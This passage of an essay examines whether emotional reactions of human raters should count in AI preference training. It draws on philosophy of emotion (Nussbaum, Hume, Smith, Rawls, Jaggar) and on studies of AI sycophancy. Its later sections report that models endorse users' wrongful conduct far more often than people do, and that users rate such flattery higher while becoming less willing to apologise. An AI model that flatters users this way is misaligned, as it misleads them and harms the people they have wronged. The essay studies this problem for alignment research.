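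The theory also implies that the way to correct a mistaken reaction is to show the rater what she got wrong, rather than to adjust her scores. For example, a rater might mark down the correcting answer because she thinks it is trying to humiliate the user. She may change her mind when a colleague points out the sentence that acknowledges his hurt. Pointing out that sentence would not help if she had given the low score because she was hungry.

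### Objections to the judgement theory

A passenger can be terrified even though she knows her plane is safe. She can recite the accident statistics and would bet a large sum on landing safely. If her fear is the judgement that she is in danger, then she believes both that she is in danger and that she isn't. People sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, but doing so is a serious failure of reason, and her problem seems milder and more ordinary.

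Nussbaum could reply that the passenger doesn't fully accept that she is safe, just as the calm mourner hasn't accepted his loss. Or she could reply that the passenger hasn't yet judged anything. In her notes, Nussbaum mentions Aristotle and Seneca on reactions that come before assent, as when a sudden sight startles someone who isn't yet afraid. Neither reply fits a passenger who has flown a hundred times, is as sure of landing safely as she is of anything, and still grips the armrest for three hours.

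Infants and animals raise a different difficulty. A dog may fear thunder, and a baby may fear a stranger, although neither could formulate the judgement that danger is near. Nussbaum accepts this, and says in her notes that not every emotion involves accepting something one could put into words. For animals, and for some human emotions, she thinks *seeing* a thing as dangerous is enough. This saves the theory, but a judgement that requires no words starts to look like a perception.

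Critics also complain that this view leaves out feeling. In *Seeing What to Do*, Döring (2007) imagines two friends looking at a gorilla in a zoo. Both consider it dangerous, but one is frightened and the other, who trusts the bars, is calm. Then the calm one notices that the cage door is open. He would still say "the gorilla is dangerous", but now he is afraid. Döring concludes that a person can make the evaluation without having the emotion, so the emotion must be something more than the evaluation.

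Nussbaum could answer that his judgement changed. He used to think that gorillas are dangerous, and now he thinks that this one may hurt *him*, which is a thought about his own flourishing. The open door changes both the facts and the feeling, so the example can't show which makes the difference. A better example would keep the beliefs the same and vary only the feeling. The plane example comes close, since the man in the next seat may have read the same statistics and be asleep.

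Nussbaum distinguishes feelings that contain a thought from those that don't. The feeling that life is empty without someone contains a thought, so she counts it as part of the judgement. Fatigue and a racing pulse contain none, and she doesn't think grief requires either. She argues that nobody would have concluded she wasn't grieving if her pulse had never risen above sixty. She seems right about the pulse, but this doesn't explain why the thought of a loss hurts.

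### Emotion as a kind of perception

Döring and the philosopher Christine Tappolet compare emotions to perceptions instead. On their theory, fearing something means experiencing it as dangerous, much as looking at a banana means experiencing it as yellow. Milona (2021) quotes Döring's example of a person who feels indignant at the harsh punishment of a toddler. The punishment seems unjust to her in the way that a cat seems to be on a mat to someone looking at it. She doesn't have to infer the injustice from a principle, so Döring argues that an emotion can justify a judgement directly.

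Treating emotions as perceptions explains the nervous passenger well. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. He isn't contradicting himself, because the way the lines look to him is not a belief about them. Fear on a plane the passenger knows is safe could be an illusion of the same sort. The view can also account for emotions in infants and animals, since they perceive things without making judgements in words. And it makes feeling part of the emotion from the start, just as the look of yellow is part of seeing yellow.

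The comparison between emotion and perception is weaker when it comes to criticism. Nobody calls a person unreasonable for seeing a straight stick as bent when half of it is under water, but it seems that a man who fears a mouse he knows is harmless ought to get over it. People also ask for reasons for fear, and can be given some, such as a dog's sharp teeth and short temper, but it would be odd to ask for someone's reasons for seeing yellow. Tappolet discusses the fact that emotions can be irrational as one of the main objections to the theory. One reply is that people can retrain their emotions. The man can't hope to see the Müller-Lyer lines as equal, but he may lose his fear of mice with time and practice, so there is some point in telling him to work on it.

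That explains why people bother to criticise fears, but it doesn't show that a fear is a perception. *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* raises the further challenge of explaining what makes one feeling a perception of danger and another a perception of injustice. Massin argues in *The reactive theory of emotions* that a person first perceives a value and then reacts to it emotionally. On that theory, the rater has already seen that the user wronged his friend, and her discomfort is a response to what she saw. The discomfort would still be evidence that she saw the wrong, as a flinch is evidence that someone saw the ball coming, but a rater who stopped feeling it could still see the wrong.

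These theories have different implications for a rater who feels distaste at the approving answer but decides, on reflection, that it is the better one. If her distaste is a judgement, she has contradicted herself and should give up one of the two judgements. If it is more like a perception, she may have rightly overruled an illusion, or she may have dismissed something she saw correctly. A developer who sees only her final choice can't tell which happened.

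### Fitting emotions and the moralistic fallacy

Most of these philosophers, whichever theory they hold, agree that an emotion can fit its object or fail to. An emotion fits when its object has the feature that the emotion presents it as having. Fear fits what is dangerous, and envy fits a rival who has something good that one lacks. The emotion must also have the right strength, so mild annoyance may fit a friend's late reply when fury does not.

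Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000) that philosophers often confuse fit with other reasons for or against an emotion. It may be mean to envy a friend who has won a prize, but she may still have won it, and it may still be worth having. In *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), they argue that a racist joke may be funny even though there are moral reasons not to be amused by it. They call it the moralistic fallacy to infer that the joke isn't funny from the fact that it would be wrong to laugh. Yao, a critic of their argument, describes the distinction as one between an emotion's moral propriety and its accuracy as a representation.

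An employer could easily commit the same fallacy about raters. He may have good reasons for wanting them calm, since anger is tiring and spoils the atmosphere of an office, but those reasons do not show that an angry rater has misjudged an answer. Likewise, a content moderator's distress at a description of abuse may damage her health and still be fitting, because the abuse is as terrible as she finds it. Her employer ought to relieve the distress, but he has no grounds for calling it a mistake. It becomes a mistake only if it affects her rating of a later, unrelated answer, such as one about tax forms.

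The fallacy also works in the other direction. Gratitude is generous and pleasant, but a user who is grateful for the approving answer may have no reason to be.

Some moral criticism of an emotion also concerns whether the emotion fits its object. Someone who tells a rater that her contempt for the user is unkind may partly mean that he isn't contemptible. And a developer can't judge how useful a rating is from fit alone. If an answer is funny but leaves the question unanswered, the rater's amusement fits the answer but doesn't show whether it helped the user.

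### Patients who feel too little

If people learn about value through their emotions, those who lose their emotions should decide badly even when their intelligence is intact. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described such patients in *Descartes' Error* (1994). A man he calls Elliot had done well in business until he developed a brain tumour, which surgeons removed along with damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. Afterwards he still scored well on intelligence and memory tests, but he couldn't keep to a schedule or hold a job. He lost his savings in a venture friends had warned him about, and he recounted all of it without distress. Another patient spent the better part of half an hour listing reasons for and against two dates for his next appointment.

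Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that bodily reactions learned from experience mark some options as good and others as bad, so that a person doesn't have to weigh every option from scratch. He and his colleagues tested it with a card game that uses four decks, two that pay $100 a card and two that pay $50. The $100 decks carry much heavier penalties, so ten cards from one of them lose $250 overall, while ten from a $50 deck gain $250. Healthy players gradually come to prefer the $50 decks, but patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, tend to keep choosing the $100 decks.

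Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, also measured how much the players' skin sweated. Before they could say what was wrong with a bad deck, healthy players began to avoid it and to sweat slightly when about to reach for it. The patients never developed this warning reaction, and some kept choosing badly even after they had worked out which decks were bad.

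Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players knew as little as earlier experimenters had thought. Those experimenters had asked broad questions about what was going on in the game. Maia and McClelland asked players to rate each deck and estimate its returns, and found that players who chose well usually knew enough to explain why. Feelings may still have helped them, but the game is no longer evidence that the feelings came before the knowledge.

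They suggested another explanation for the patients' choices. The generous decks look better at first, before the large penalties appear, and people with this kind of damage find it hard to unlearn that early preference. When Fellows and Farah (2005, *Cerebral Cortex*) rearranged the cards so that the penalties came early, patients with similar frontal-lobe damage played about as well as healthy people.

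So the card game is weak evidence that feelings detect value before thought does. Elliot's history is more striking, but brain damage seldom removes just one ability, so something other than his lack of emotion may have ruined his decisions. Even if Damasio is right, he has shown only that people need some emotion to decide well, and any particular emotion could still be mistaken.

### Emotion in judgements about technology

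Sabine Roeser, a philosopher of technology, applies a theory of this kind to risk in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018). Engineers and economists commonly measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. When members of the public react more strongly than that number warrants, experts often blame emotion. Roeser replies that the public may have noticed something the number omits. Suppose mountaineering and a chemical plant each cause one death a year in the same valley. The climbers chose their risk, while the plant's owners imposed a risk on the neighbours and kept the profits. A neighbour's indignation responds to that difference, and Roeser regards such emotions as a source of moral knowledge about consent and fairness.

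She accepts that the public can be wrong. People's fears can rest on false beliefs about how a technology works, and for those she recommends evidence. Their fears can also be selfish, and then sympathy for others may correct them. A strength of her account is that one emotion can reveal the faults of another. Its weakness is that a sincere opponent of the plant and a man who simply dislikes its owners may feel equally indignant, and neither can tell from the feeling alone whether it comes from a sincere objection or from dislike.

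In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester draw on psychological research to argue that affect plays a part in all moral judgement, and that people judge an act by perceiving one person as harming another who is vulnerable. The title refers to a principle of cybernetics, the study of control systems, that a controller's responses must be at least as varied as the disturbances it has to handle. They conclude that a formal description of human values must include affect and the perspective of the person judging, or it will be too simple to guide an AI system.

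If affect is present in every moral judgement, a developer can't clean a set of moral ratings by discarding the emotional ones, because none would remain. The developer also can't use the presence of affect to identify the sound ratings.

### What the uncomfortable rater may have noticed

Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers about the quarrel, and 60 choose the correcting one, 30 of them because the approving answer made them uncomfortable. If a developer discards those 30 ratings as emotional, 30 votes remain for correction and 40 for approval. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the fitted reward gap moves from about 0.41 in favour of correction to about 0.29 in favour of approval. Further training would then tend to make the model tell people like the user that they were right.

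Those 30 raters may have found it hard to name a guideline that the approving answer broke. It was polite, and it gave the user the reassurance he was hoping for. But it wrongly ignored the friend, and the raters may have noticed this by feeling uncomfortable on her behalf. If so, the developer has deleted the information he was paying for. However, some of the raters may have been reacting to a cruel message they had received themselves that week.

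The 40 raters who preferred approval deserve the same consideration. Some of them may have liked that answer because they thought the user was hurt and needed support, and he may well have been hurt. Their sympathy and the other raters' discomfort can both be fitting, since a person can be hurt and also have treated his friend badly. But if some raters feel that the message was fair and others feel that it was cruel, they can't all be right.

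## The view that reactions count once they have been examined

When raters' feelings about the harsh message conflict, someone has to work out which to trust. On the third view, each feeling is a first judgment that a rater may reverse when she looks again. If the approving answer makes her uneasy, she should examine the unease before deciding whether to count it.

The examination view builds on Nussbaum's account by adding tests of whether an emotion is mistaken. Philosophers have proposed such tests since the eighteenth century, and the tests don't all exclude the same reactions.

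### Hume's general point of view

David Hume thought that people feel moral approval and blame rather than reason their way to them. He traced these feelings largely to sympathy, which passes one person's pleasure or pain to another. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume raises an objection to this view. People sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with their countrymen than with foreigners, yet they approve of the same qualities equally in China and in England. If sympathy varies and approval doesn't, approval seems to come from something else.

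He answers that people correct for their position, as they do with sight. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody concludes that it is less beautiful. A man may feel more warmly towards a diligent servant than towards Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history books. He still doesn't rank the servant's character higher, because he knows how he would feel if he had been as close to Brutus. To make this correction, a person sets aside his own interest and sympathises with those who deal with the person he is judging.

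In the quarrel, Hume's point of view is mainly the friend's, so a rater who takes it has to imagine receiving the message, even though the user wrote the prompt and the friend is absent from the conversation. The user can correct his anger at her in the same way. Hume says that people naturally blame anyone who opposes them, and that they correct this by remembering that the other person has interests too.

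Hume says that people learn to correct their sentiments, or at least their language when the sentiments don't change. A rating can be corrected in the same way as language, since a rater can still enjoy the approving answer while marking it as the worse one.

His reason for the correction is practical. If people judged only from their own position, they would constantly contradict one another, and would contradict themselves whenever their situation changed. That is a good reason to share a point of view, but the shared view can still be wrong. If everyone who deals with a man despises him for his religion, someone who sympathises with them will judge him consistently but unjustly.

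In a later essay, "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), Hume looks for a rule that could confirm one person's sentiment and condemn another's. He finds it in the joint verdict of true judges, critics who have good sense, delicate perception and practice, have compared many works, and are free from prejudice. He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask and both call it good, except that one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The company laughs at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

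The two men's odd reactions turned out to be evidence because the key was in the cask whether or not anyone could taste it. In the quarrel, the closest thing to the key is the line that served only to hurt, because an uneasy rater can point to it. Many disagreements about tone don't come from anything a rater could point to. Hume allows for some of these, since he thinks a young man and an old one may love different poets without either being wrong. Two careful raters might differ in the same way about how blunt an answer should be.

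### Smith's impartial spectator

Hume's friend Adam Smith applied the test to judging one's own conduct. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he says that a person who does this divides himself into an examiner and the person examined. The examiner asks whether a fair onlooker, imagining himself in the same situation, could share the feelings that led him to act. He approves of his conduct if the onlooker could share them and condemns it if not.

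This onlooker, the impartial spectator, approves of a feeling by sharing it, so he can also approve of only part of it. Someone who knew what both friends had done might share most of the anger in the user's message, but not the part in the line that served only to hurt. That response is more useful to the user than a general instruction to calm down.

Smith also separates the wish for praise from the wish to deserve it. He writes that a person who praises us for something we didn't do "applauds not us, but another person", and he thinks a woman who paints her face should take little pleasure in compliments on her complexion. Similarly, if the user left his own provocation out of the story, the AI is praising a message that somebody else might have written, and the user has just as little reason to be pleased. He may be pleased anyway, and his thumbs-up will look the same in the data as one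 from a user who told the whole story.

Smith thinks people need general rules because they judge themselves badly when their emotions are strong. They form these rules from their reactions to other people's conduct. In his example, a man sees someone murder a friend who loved and trusted the murderer. The witness detests the act before he has any rule against murder, and the rule forms from many such reactions. Rating guidelines can steady an angry rater in the same way, but they also preserve any mistakes in the reactions they were based on. Some guidelines can also be more exact than others. Smith compares the rules of justice to the rules of grammar, and the rules of the other virtues to a critic's advice on elegant writing. A company can write a precise rule against stating the wrong dose of a medicine, but not one for when candour becomes unkind.

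In 1790, the year he died, Smith added a chapter called *Of the Corruption of Our Moral Sentiments*. He wrote that the most universal cause of this corruption is our disposition to admire the rich and powerful and neglect the poor, though he also thought this disposition helped to keep society in order. Respect for wealth, he said, feels so much like respect for wisdom that an inattentive person easily mistakes one for the other. He also thought that royal courts value the ability to please more than the ability to serve. As an example, he described courtiers smiling at the old Duke of Sully's unfashionable appearance. Sully told Louis XIII that the king's father used to send the buffoons out of the room before asking for Sully's advice.

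A rater runs a similar risk if she mistakes a scholarly tone for knowledge. Smith adds that most people who admire greatness have nothing to gain by it. So a rater could set her own interest aside, as Hume advises, and still give an answer extra credit for sounding like a professor.

### Rawls's considered judgements

The standard of considered judgement comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) needed moral judgements to test principles of justice against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains his conditions as the ability, the opportunity and the motive to judge well. Fear or distress can take away the opportunity, and a person who stands to gain or lose by the result may lack the motive. Rawls also sets aside hesitant judgements.

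Judgements that pass examination can still be revised. In the method Rawls called reflective equilibrium, people adjust their principles and judgements to fit each other until the two are consistent.

Companies could apply Rawls's conditions more easily than Hume's or Smith's tests, because the conditions mostly concern the rater's situation. A developer could leave out ratings users give to answers about their own quarrels, ratings that follow a distressing task, and ratings the rater marked as unsure. The developer wouldn't need to decide who was right.

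The rules are convenient, but the one about being upset ignores what upset the rater. It treats distress from a bad night the same as distress at a cruel line, which may come from having understood the line. The rule about hesitation can exclude people who hesitate because they see that the case is hard. Some philosophers avoid both problems by starting from all of a person's opinions and using reflective equilibrium to remove the mistakes, but this takes far more reflection than anyone can give to each of a hundred thousand comparisons.

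### Brady on attention

Michael Brady argues in *Emotional Insight* (2013) that emotions can be useful even when they are wrong, because they prompt us to look for evidence. He rejects the comparison between emotion and perception. Someone who sees a red jumper in good light normally has all the reason he needs to believe that it is red, so he stops looking. But when a noise downstairs frightens someone, his fear keeps his attention on it, so he listens harder and tries to remember whether he locked the back door or let the cat in. What he finds out justifies his belief about whether there is an intruder, and his fear then adds nothing to the justification.

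On Brady's account, emotions are useful because they direct attention to something that may matter and keep it there while the person looks for reasons. The uneasy rater should therefore reread the approving answer. If she notices that it never mentions how the friend might feel, she can give that as her reason and no longer needs to rely on the unease. If an honest search finds nothing, the unease should count for little. This is stricter than the perceptual theory, on which an unexplained feeling may still be some evidence, as an unexplained glimpse is.

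But an emotion can also bias the search it starts. Smith quotes the French philosopher Malebranche's remark that the passions "all justify themselves" as long as we feel them. Someone angry with a friend looks for more reasons to be angry and, if they have been friends for a while, will find some. Brady accepts that emotions can misdirect attention and thinks people have to learn to control it, so his proposal depends on a skill that raters may not have.

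### Tracing a reaction to its cause

Another test, which philosophers call debunking, is based on what causes a reaction. An evaluator changes one feature at a time to see which ones change the reaction, then decides whether those features have any bearing on the value in question. If a feature has none, the evaluator discounts the reaction to the extent that it depends on that feature.

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene has argued this way about moral intuitions, notably in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008). Most people think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Most think it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, though this would also kill one to save five. In experiments Greene and his colleagues published in 2009, about a third of participants approved of pushing the man, but around six in ten approved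 of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. So part of the reaction depends on whether muscular force is used on the victim. Greene points out that nobody advising a friend on a footbridge would first ask whether she planned to use her hands or a switch. He concludes that the intuition deserves less trust, and that people should give more weight to the consequences.

Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that Greene's argument depends on the premise that muscular force makes no moral difference, which no brain scan or survey can establish. People reach that premise by thinking about cases and judging them, so they rely on the kind of moral intuition that Greene set out to examine. Berker argues that once they have the premise, the argument doesn't need the findings about the brain.

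Greene later granted that a moral premise is necessary, but said it can be one that almost everybody accepts. For example, if research shows that juries sentence defendants differently according to race, concluding that those juries judge badly requires only the premise that race shouldn't matter.

That reply works for race and for a rater's headache, but not for warmth. Suppose an experiment shows that raters prefer the approving answer only because it is warmer, and that they switch once someone rewrites the correcting answer in a kinder tone. One developer may say that tone has no bearing on whether advice is good. Another may say that warmth is part of the quality, because a hurt person can't take in advice that seems contemptuous. Knowing the cause of the preference doesn't settle which developer is right. The debunking test is therefore most decisive about incidental emotions, which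 were already the easy case.

### Who can afford to be calm

Rawls's conditions favour the calm judge, and Smith's spectator is calmer than the person he examines. In *Love and Knowledge* (1989), the philosopher Alison Jaggar argues that a similar ideal, the dispassionate investigator, gives authority to groups that society already regards as rational and takes it from those it regards as emotional. The more forcefully the latter protest, the more emotional they appear and the easier they are to dismiss.

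Jaggar calls feelings that conflict with a society's accepted values "outlaw emotions." Her examples include anger at a racist joke that one is supposed to find funny, and a woman's discomfort or fear when a man's attention is supposed to flatter her. People who are badly harmed by existing arrangements are more likely to have such feelings. Someone who is the only one to feel this way may not be able to name the feelings and may even doubt her own sanity, but they can be the first sign that something is wrong.

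Amia Srinivasan similarly argues in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that anger can be apt, or fitting, even if expressing it does the angry person no good. She is replying to critics of angry protesters, who often say that anger makes things worse. Someone who must choose between feeling the anger that her situation warrants and protecting her own interests suffers a further injustice, which Srinivasan calls affective injustice.

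This is the most serious objection to the examination view, because a rule that requires calm can apply to everyone equally and still favour one side. Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers. Twenty of them have received a message like this from a friend, and all twenty choose the correcting answer. Reading the prompt has upset sixteen of them. The other 80 split evenly, with four upset raters on each side, so the correcting answer wins by 60 to 40. If the developer drops everyone who was upset, it wins by only 40 to 36, and the fitted reward gap falls from about 0.41 to about 0.11. The rule has removed 16 of the 20 raters who know what it is like to receive such a message. They may have been reading their own history into the user's quarrel, or they may have understood it, and the rule removes them in either case.

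Someone who defends examining reactions can reply that calm needs explaining as much as anger does. Smith imagines a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man expresses his sorrow, reflects on how fragile life is, and then sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. His calm comes from his distance from the disaster, not its size. Hume says that the "reason" which opposes our passions is itself only a calm and general passion. On that account a calm rater is also reacting, and she too should ask whether she is calm because the message was harmless or because she has never received one like it.

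The principle holds under this reply, but it is hard to apply because nothing prompts a calm person to examine herself. Schwarz and Clore thought that people look harder for the cause of a bad mood than of a good one. If raters decide when to examine a reaction, the upset ones will probably do most of the examining and withdrawing. A fair procedure would have to ask every rater the same questions, including those who felt nothing.

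Angry reactions need examining too. Jaggar asks which outlaw emotions people should endorse, and answers that an emotion is appropriate if it helps to create a society in which everyone thrives, or would belong in one. That aim seems reasonable, but it gives a rater very little help in choosing between two answers about a quarrel.

### Recording reasons as well as preferences

Two proposals about AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human values, come close to the examination view. Both start from the premise that a preference comparison contains little information.

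*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences shouldn't be the final standard for an AI system, because people construct them from reasons and values. It proposes modeling a choice in three steps. A person evaluates the options under each value that matters to her, such as honesty or kindness, then weighs those values against one another where she can, and finally decides. Sometimes she can't weigh them. A rater may find the correcting answer more honest and the approving one more comforting, and be unable to say which is better overall. A scale with a tie in the middle can only record this as a tie, even though she hasn't judged the answers equally good.

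Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that developers misdescribe what paid raters do. A company that asks which answer is more truthful or less harmful is asking raters to judge by that standard, not to say what they would personally enjoy. Users might say that they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories and still think, all things considered, that it shouldn't write them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore have developers aim at the standards that suit a system's role, and have the people affected negotiate what those standards are. For a general assistant, they would be the standards of a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that if a user wishes someone harm out of anger, a good assistant might dissuade him from acting against his better nature.

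Their advice on choosing raters also partly answers Jaggar's objection. They suggest selecting people whom a harm affects most directly, partly because such people tend to know more about it. In cases of serious disagreement, they would perhaps give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. The twenty raters who had received such messages would then have more influence. But if the strongest objector gets all the weight, one person's mistaken anger could decide the matter.

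A rater following this account would record the standard she was applying and judge honesty and kindness separately. She could also report that she couldn't weigh one against the other.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want records with more structure, which they call thick models of value. The name recalls the thick concepts of philosophy, such as cruelty, which both describe and evaluate. They object that preferences mix values with impulse, social pressure and addiction. Someone who puts his career before his relationships leaves the same record whether he is ambitious or under pressure from others. Economists have tried to exclude choices that people make under distorting conditions, but Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding which conditions distort a choice already requires judging how people should live. Berker made much the same point against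 Greene.

They don't think that writing values down as ordinary text solves the problem, because people then contribute slogans. One alternative they describe is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Some participants at first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have an abortion because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they paid attention to whether she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience and connect the choice to her own faith and conscience.

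Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one of these values to another in that situation. Their judgements form a network called the moral graph, which developers can use to find the values that participants consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

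That is encouraging evidence that people will accept the procedure, but they could accept it and still choose the wrong values. Edelman and colleagues themselves also warn that, after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to tell what a person would have said unprompted from what she accepted when the system suggested it. Interviews about values conducted by a language model could create the same difficulty. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

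Applied to ratings, their approach would record what the rater paid attention to when she chose, which is close to what Brady thinks emotions are good for. An entry for the quarrel might be "whether the answer helps him see the message as his friend would". "Honesty is the best policy" would not qualify because it is a slogan, and "keeps him using the product" would not qualify because it is only a means.

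Both kinds of record depend on raters being able to state their reasons, so they capture little from a rater who feels that something is wrong with the approving answer but can't yet say what. Jaggar's outlaw emotions are often like this, which is a reason to let raters record unexplained unease and have someone else review the comparison.

### Three questions about the harsh message

A rater has no time for moral philosophy between two comparisons, but she could ask herself three questions.

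A rater should ask herself what she is reacting to. She should try to find the words in the answer that set off the feeling, then imagine the answer without them. If she dislikes an answer that corrects the user, the cause may be a sneering sentence, which is a fair reason to mark it down. It may also be that she wrote a similar message herself last month, or that her back hurts, and neither is a fair reason. If she likes the answer, she might check whether she would like the same advice in plainer language, since it may have impressed her only by sounding like a therapist. She should ask the same question when she feels nothing, because she may have read a cruel line too fast to react to it.

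A rater can also ask whether she would react the same way in another person's place. The friend's place is the obvious one to try, but Smith's spectator has to enter into the user's feelings as well. The friend may see the approving answer as a third person joining in the attack, while the user may feel that the correcting answer is a stranger lecturing him when he is already miserable. After trying both places, the rater might still prefer the correcting answer but mark it down for not acknowledging that the user was hurt too. The exercise is limited because she knows the friend only through the user's account and will fill in the rest from people she has known.

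People can test a reaction by asking, "Would I stand by this tomorrow?" Smith thought that "the man of to-day" can look coolly at what yesterday's passion made him do. Asking the question is a good way to catch reactions caused by tiredness or passing irritation. It works less well for the user, because Smith also noticed that people who are ashamed of what they did will deliberately stir up their old resentments to avoid thinking badly of themselves. A user who still stands by his message the next morning may have been right, or he may be avoiding an apology. A paid rater has less to defend, since she didn't send the message, and a company could check her answer by showing her the same pair again a day later.

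Two raters may ask all three questions honestly and still disagree about how much candour would help a miserable person. Hume would probably have accepted their disagreement, as he accepted that young and old men prefer different poets.

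## Do people give high ratings to answers that please them but serve them badly?

Supporters of the three views all accept that people enjoy being agreed with. They disagree about how much weight to give a high rating for an agreeable answer, which depends partly on how often people enjoy answers that leave them worse off.

For early evidence, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed existing human comparisons of answers in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* to find which features predicted the preferred answer. One of the best predictors was whether the answer matched the user's views. This doesn't mean that raters chose badly, because the user may be right. If a user thinks Canberra is the capital of Australia, any competent model will agree, and raters should prefer that answer. To show that people reward answers that harm them, a study has to measure separately how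 much they liked an answer and how it affected them.

### Being told one was right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues took both measurements in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They used quarrels much like the one between the user and his friend.

They first measured how often 11 AI models take the user's side. They reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but that figure is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. The models averaged about 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. A preprint of the study, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, gives the rate for each model, from 77% for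 a small Mistral model to 94% for DeepSeek.

The overall 49 appears to be the average of that 48 and two other results. The first comes from 2,000 posts on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and her co-authors picked posts where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The second comes from a set of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts. The models endorsed 47% of them, again counting only clear positions.

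Most replies didn't take a clear position. GPT-4o took one in only 632 of its 2,981 replies to the advice requests. When all replies are counted, GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user's action in 19% and people did so in 12%. Two of the eleven models no longer approved more often than people. The others still did, but the gap is much smaller than the figure of 49. Cheng and her co-authors ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models that companies have since replaced.

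They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how approval affects people. In the first, each participant read one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum and imagined being the person who had posted it. In one quarrel, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a Christmas gathering at his brother's house, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Reddit's readers had found all four posters in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Participants didn't know either verdict. They read an AI answer that said they were or weren't in the wrong, wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, and filled in a questionnaire. The second experiment used the same quarrels but told some participants that a person had written the answer.

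In the third, people discussed a past conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Cheng and her co-authors had instructed the model to treat the user's conduct either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, and to stay polite and empathic in both cases.

The table gives the effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, named author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
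|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

The measure of willingness to repair combines three statements: that one should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about oneself. Willingness fell by 28%, 21% and 10% in the three experiments. In the messages to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. People in the live chat were 13% more willing to use the approving model again.

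A difference of 0.46 on a seven-point scale could have a large effect after training. The published confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If so, someone who talked to the approving model would give a higher rating than someone who talked to the disapproving one about 59% of the time. A reward model that learned this preference would score approving answers about 0.36 higher, and with τ at 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of an approving answer by about 38. This is a rough estimate, because people who see two answers side by side may choose differently from people who see only one.

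### Did the approving answers serve people badly?

The two experiments with imagined quarrels at least have an outside standard, the judgement of Reddit's readers. By that standard, the approving answer misled people, and they rated it higher.

The live chat has no such standard, because nobody judged who was right in the participants' own conflicts. The experimenters had asked for cases in which reasonable people could side with either party. The disapproving model condemned users whatever they had done, so it gave bad advice to those who had behaved well. If such users became less willing to apologise after talking to the approving model instead, that did no harm. The most realistic of the three experiments therefore shows that approval makes people less willing to apologise, but not how many of them owed an apology.

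None of the experiments included a neutral answer either. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took neutral answers as approval. Without a neutral answer, nobody can tell how much of the gap in ratings comes from pleasure at being approved of and how much from irritation at being condemned. The difference matters for the remedy, because irritation at a model instructed to condemn everybody may be appropriate.

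Cheng and her co-authors also analysed the live chats and found that the approving model invited the user to consider the other person's view in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the disapproving model did. A rater who takes Hume's general point of view would notice this, but most participants didn't. In their written impressions, about 7% of those who had talked to the approving model called it objective or unbiased, nearly the same share as among those who had talked to the disapproving one (about 8%).

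### Endorsement or warmth

People may have liked the approving answers only because they were friendlier. Cheng and her co-authors tested this in their first experiment by writing each verdict in two styles. One was plain and rather mechanical, and the other sounded like a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you".

The style had no detectable effect on how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends. The endorsement itself changed their minds. If a developer made a model sound less warm but it still told people they were right, the harm would remain and might be harder to spot.

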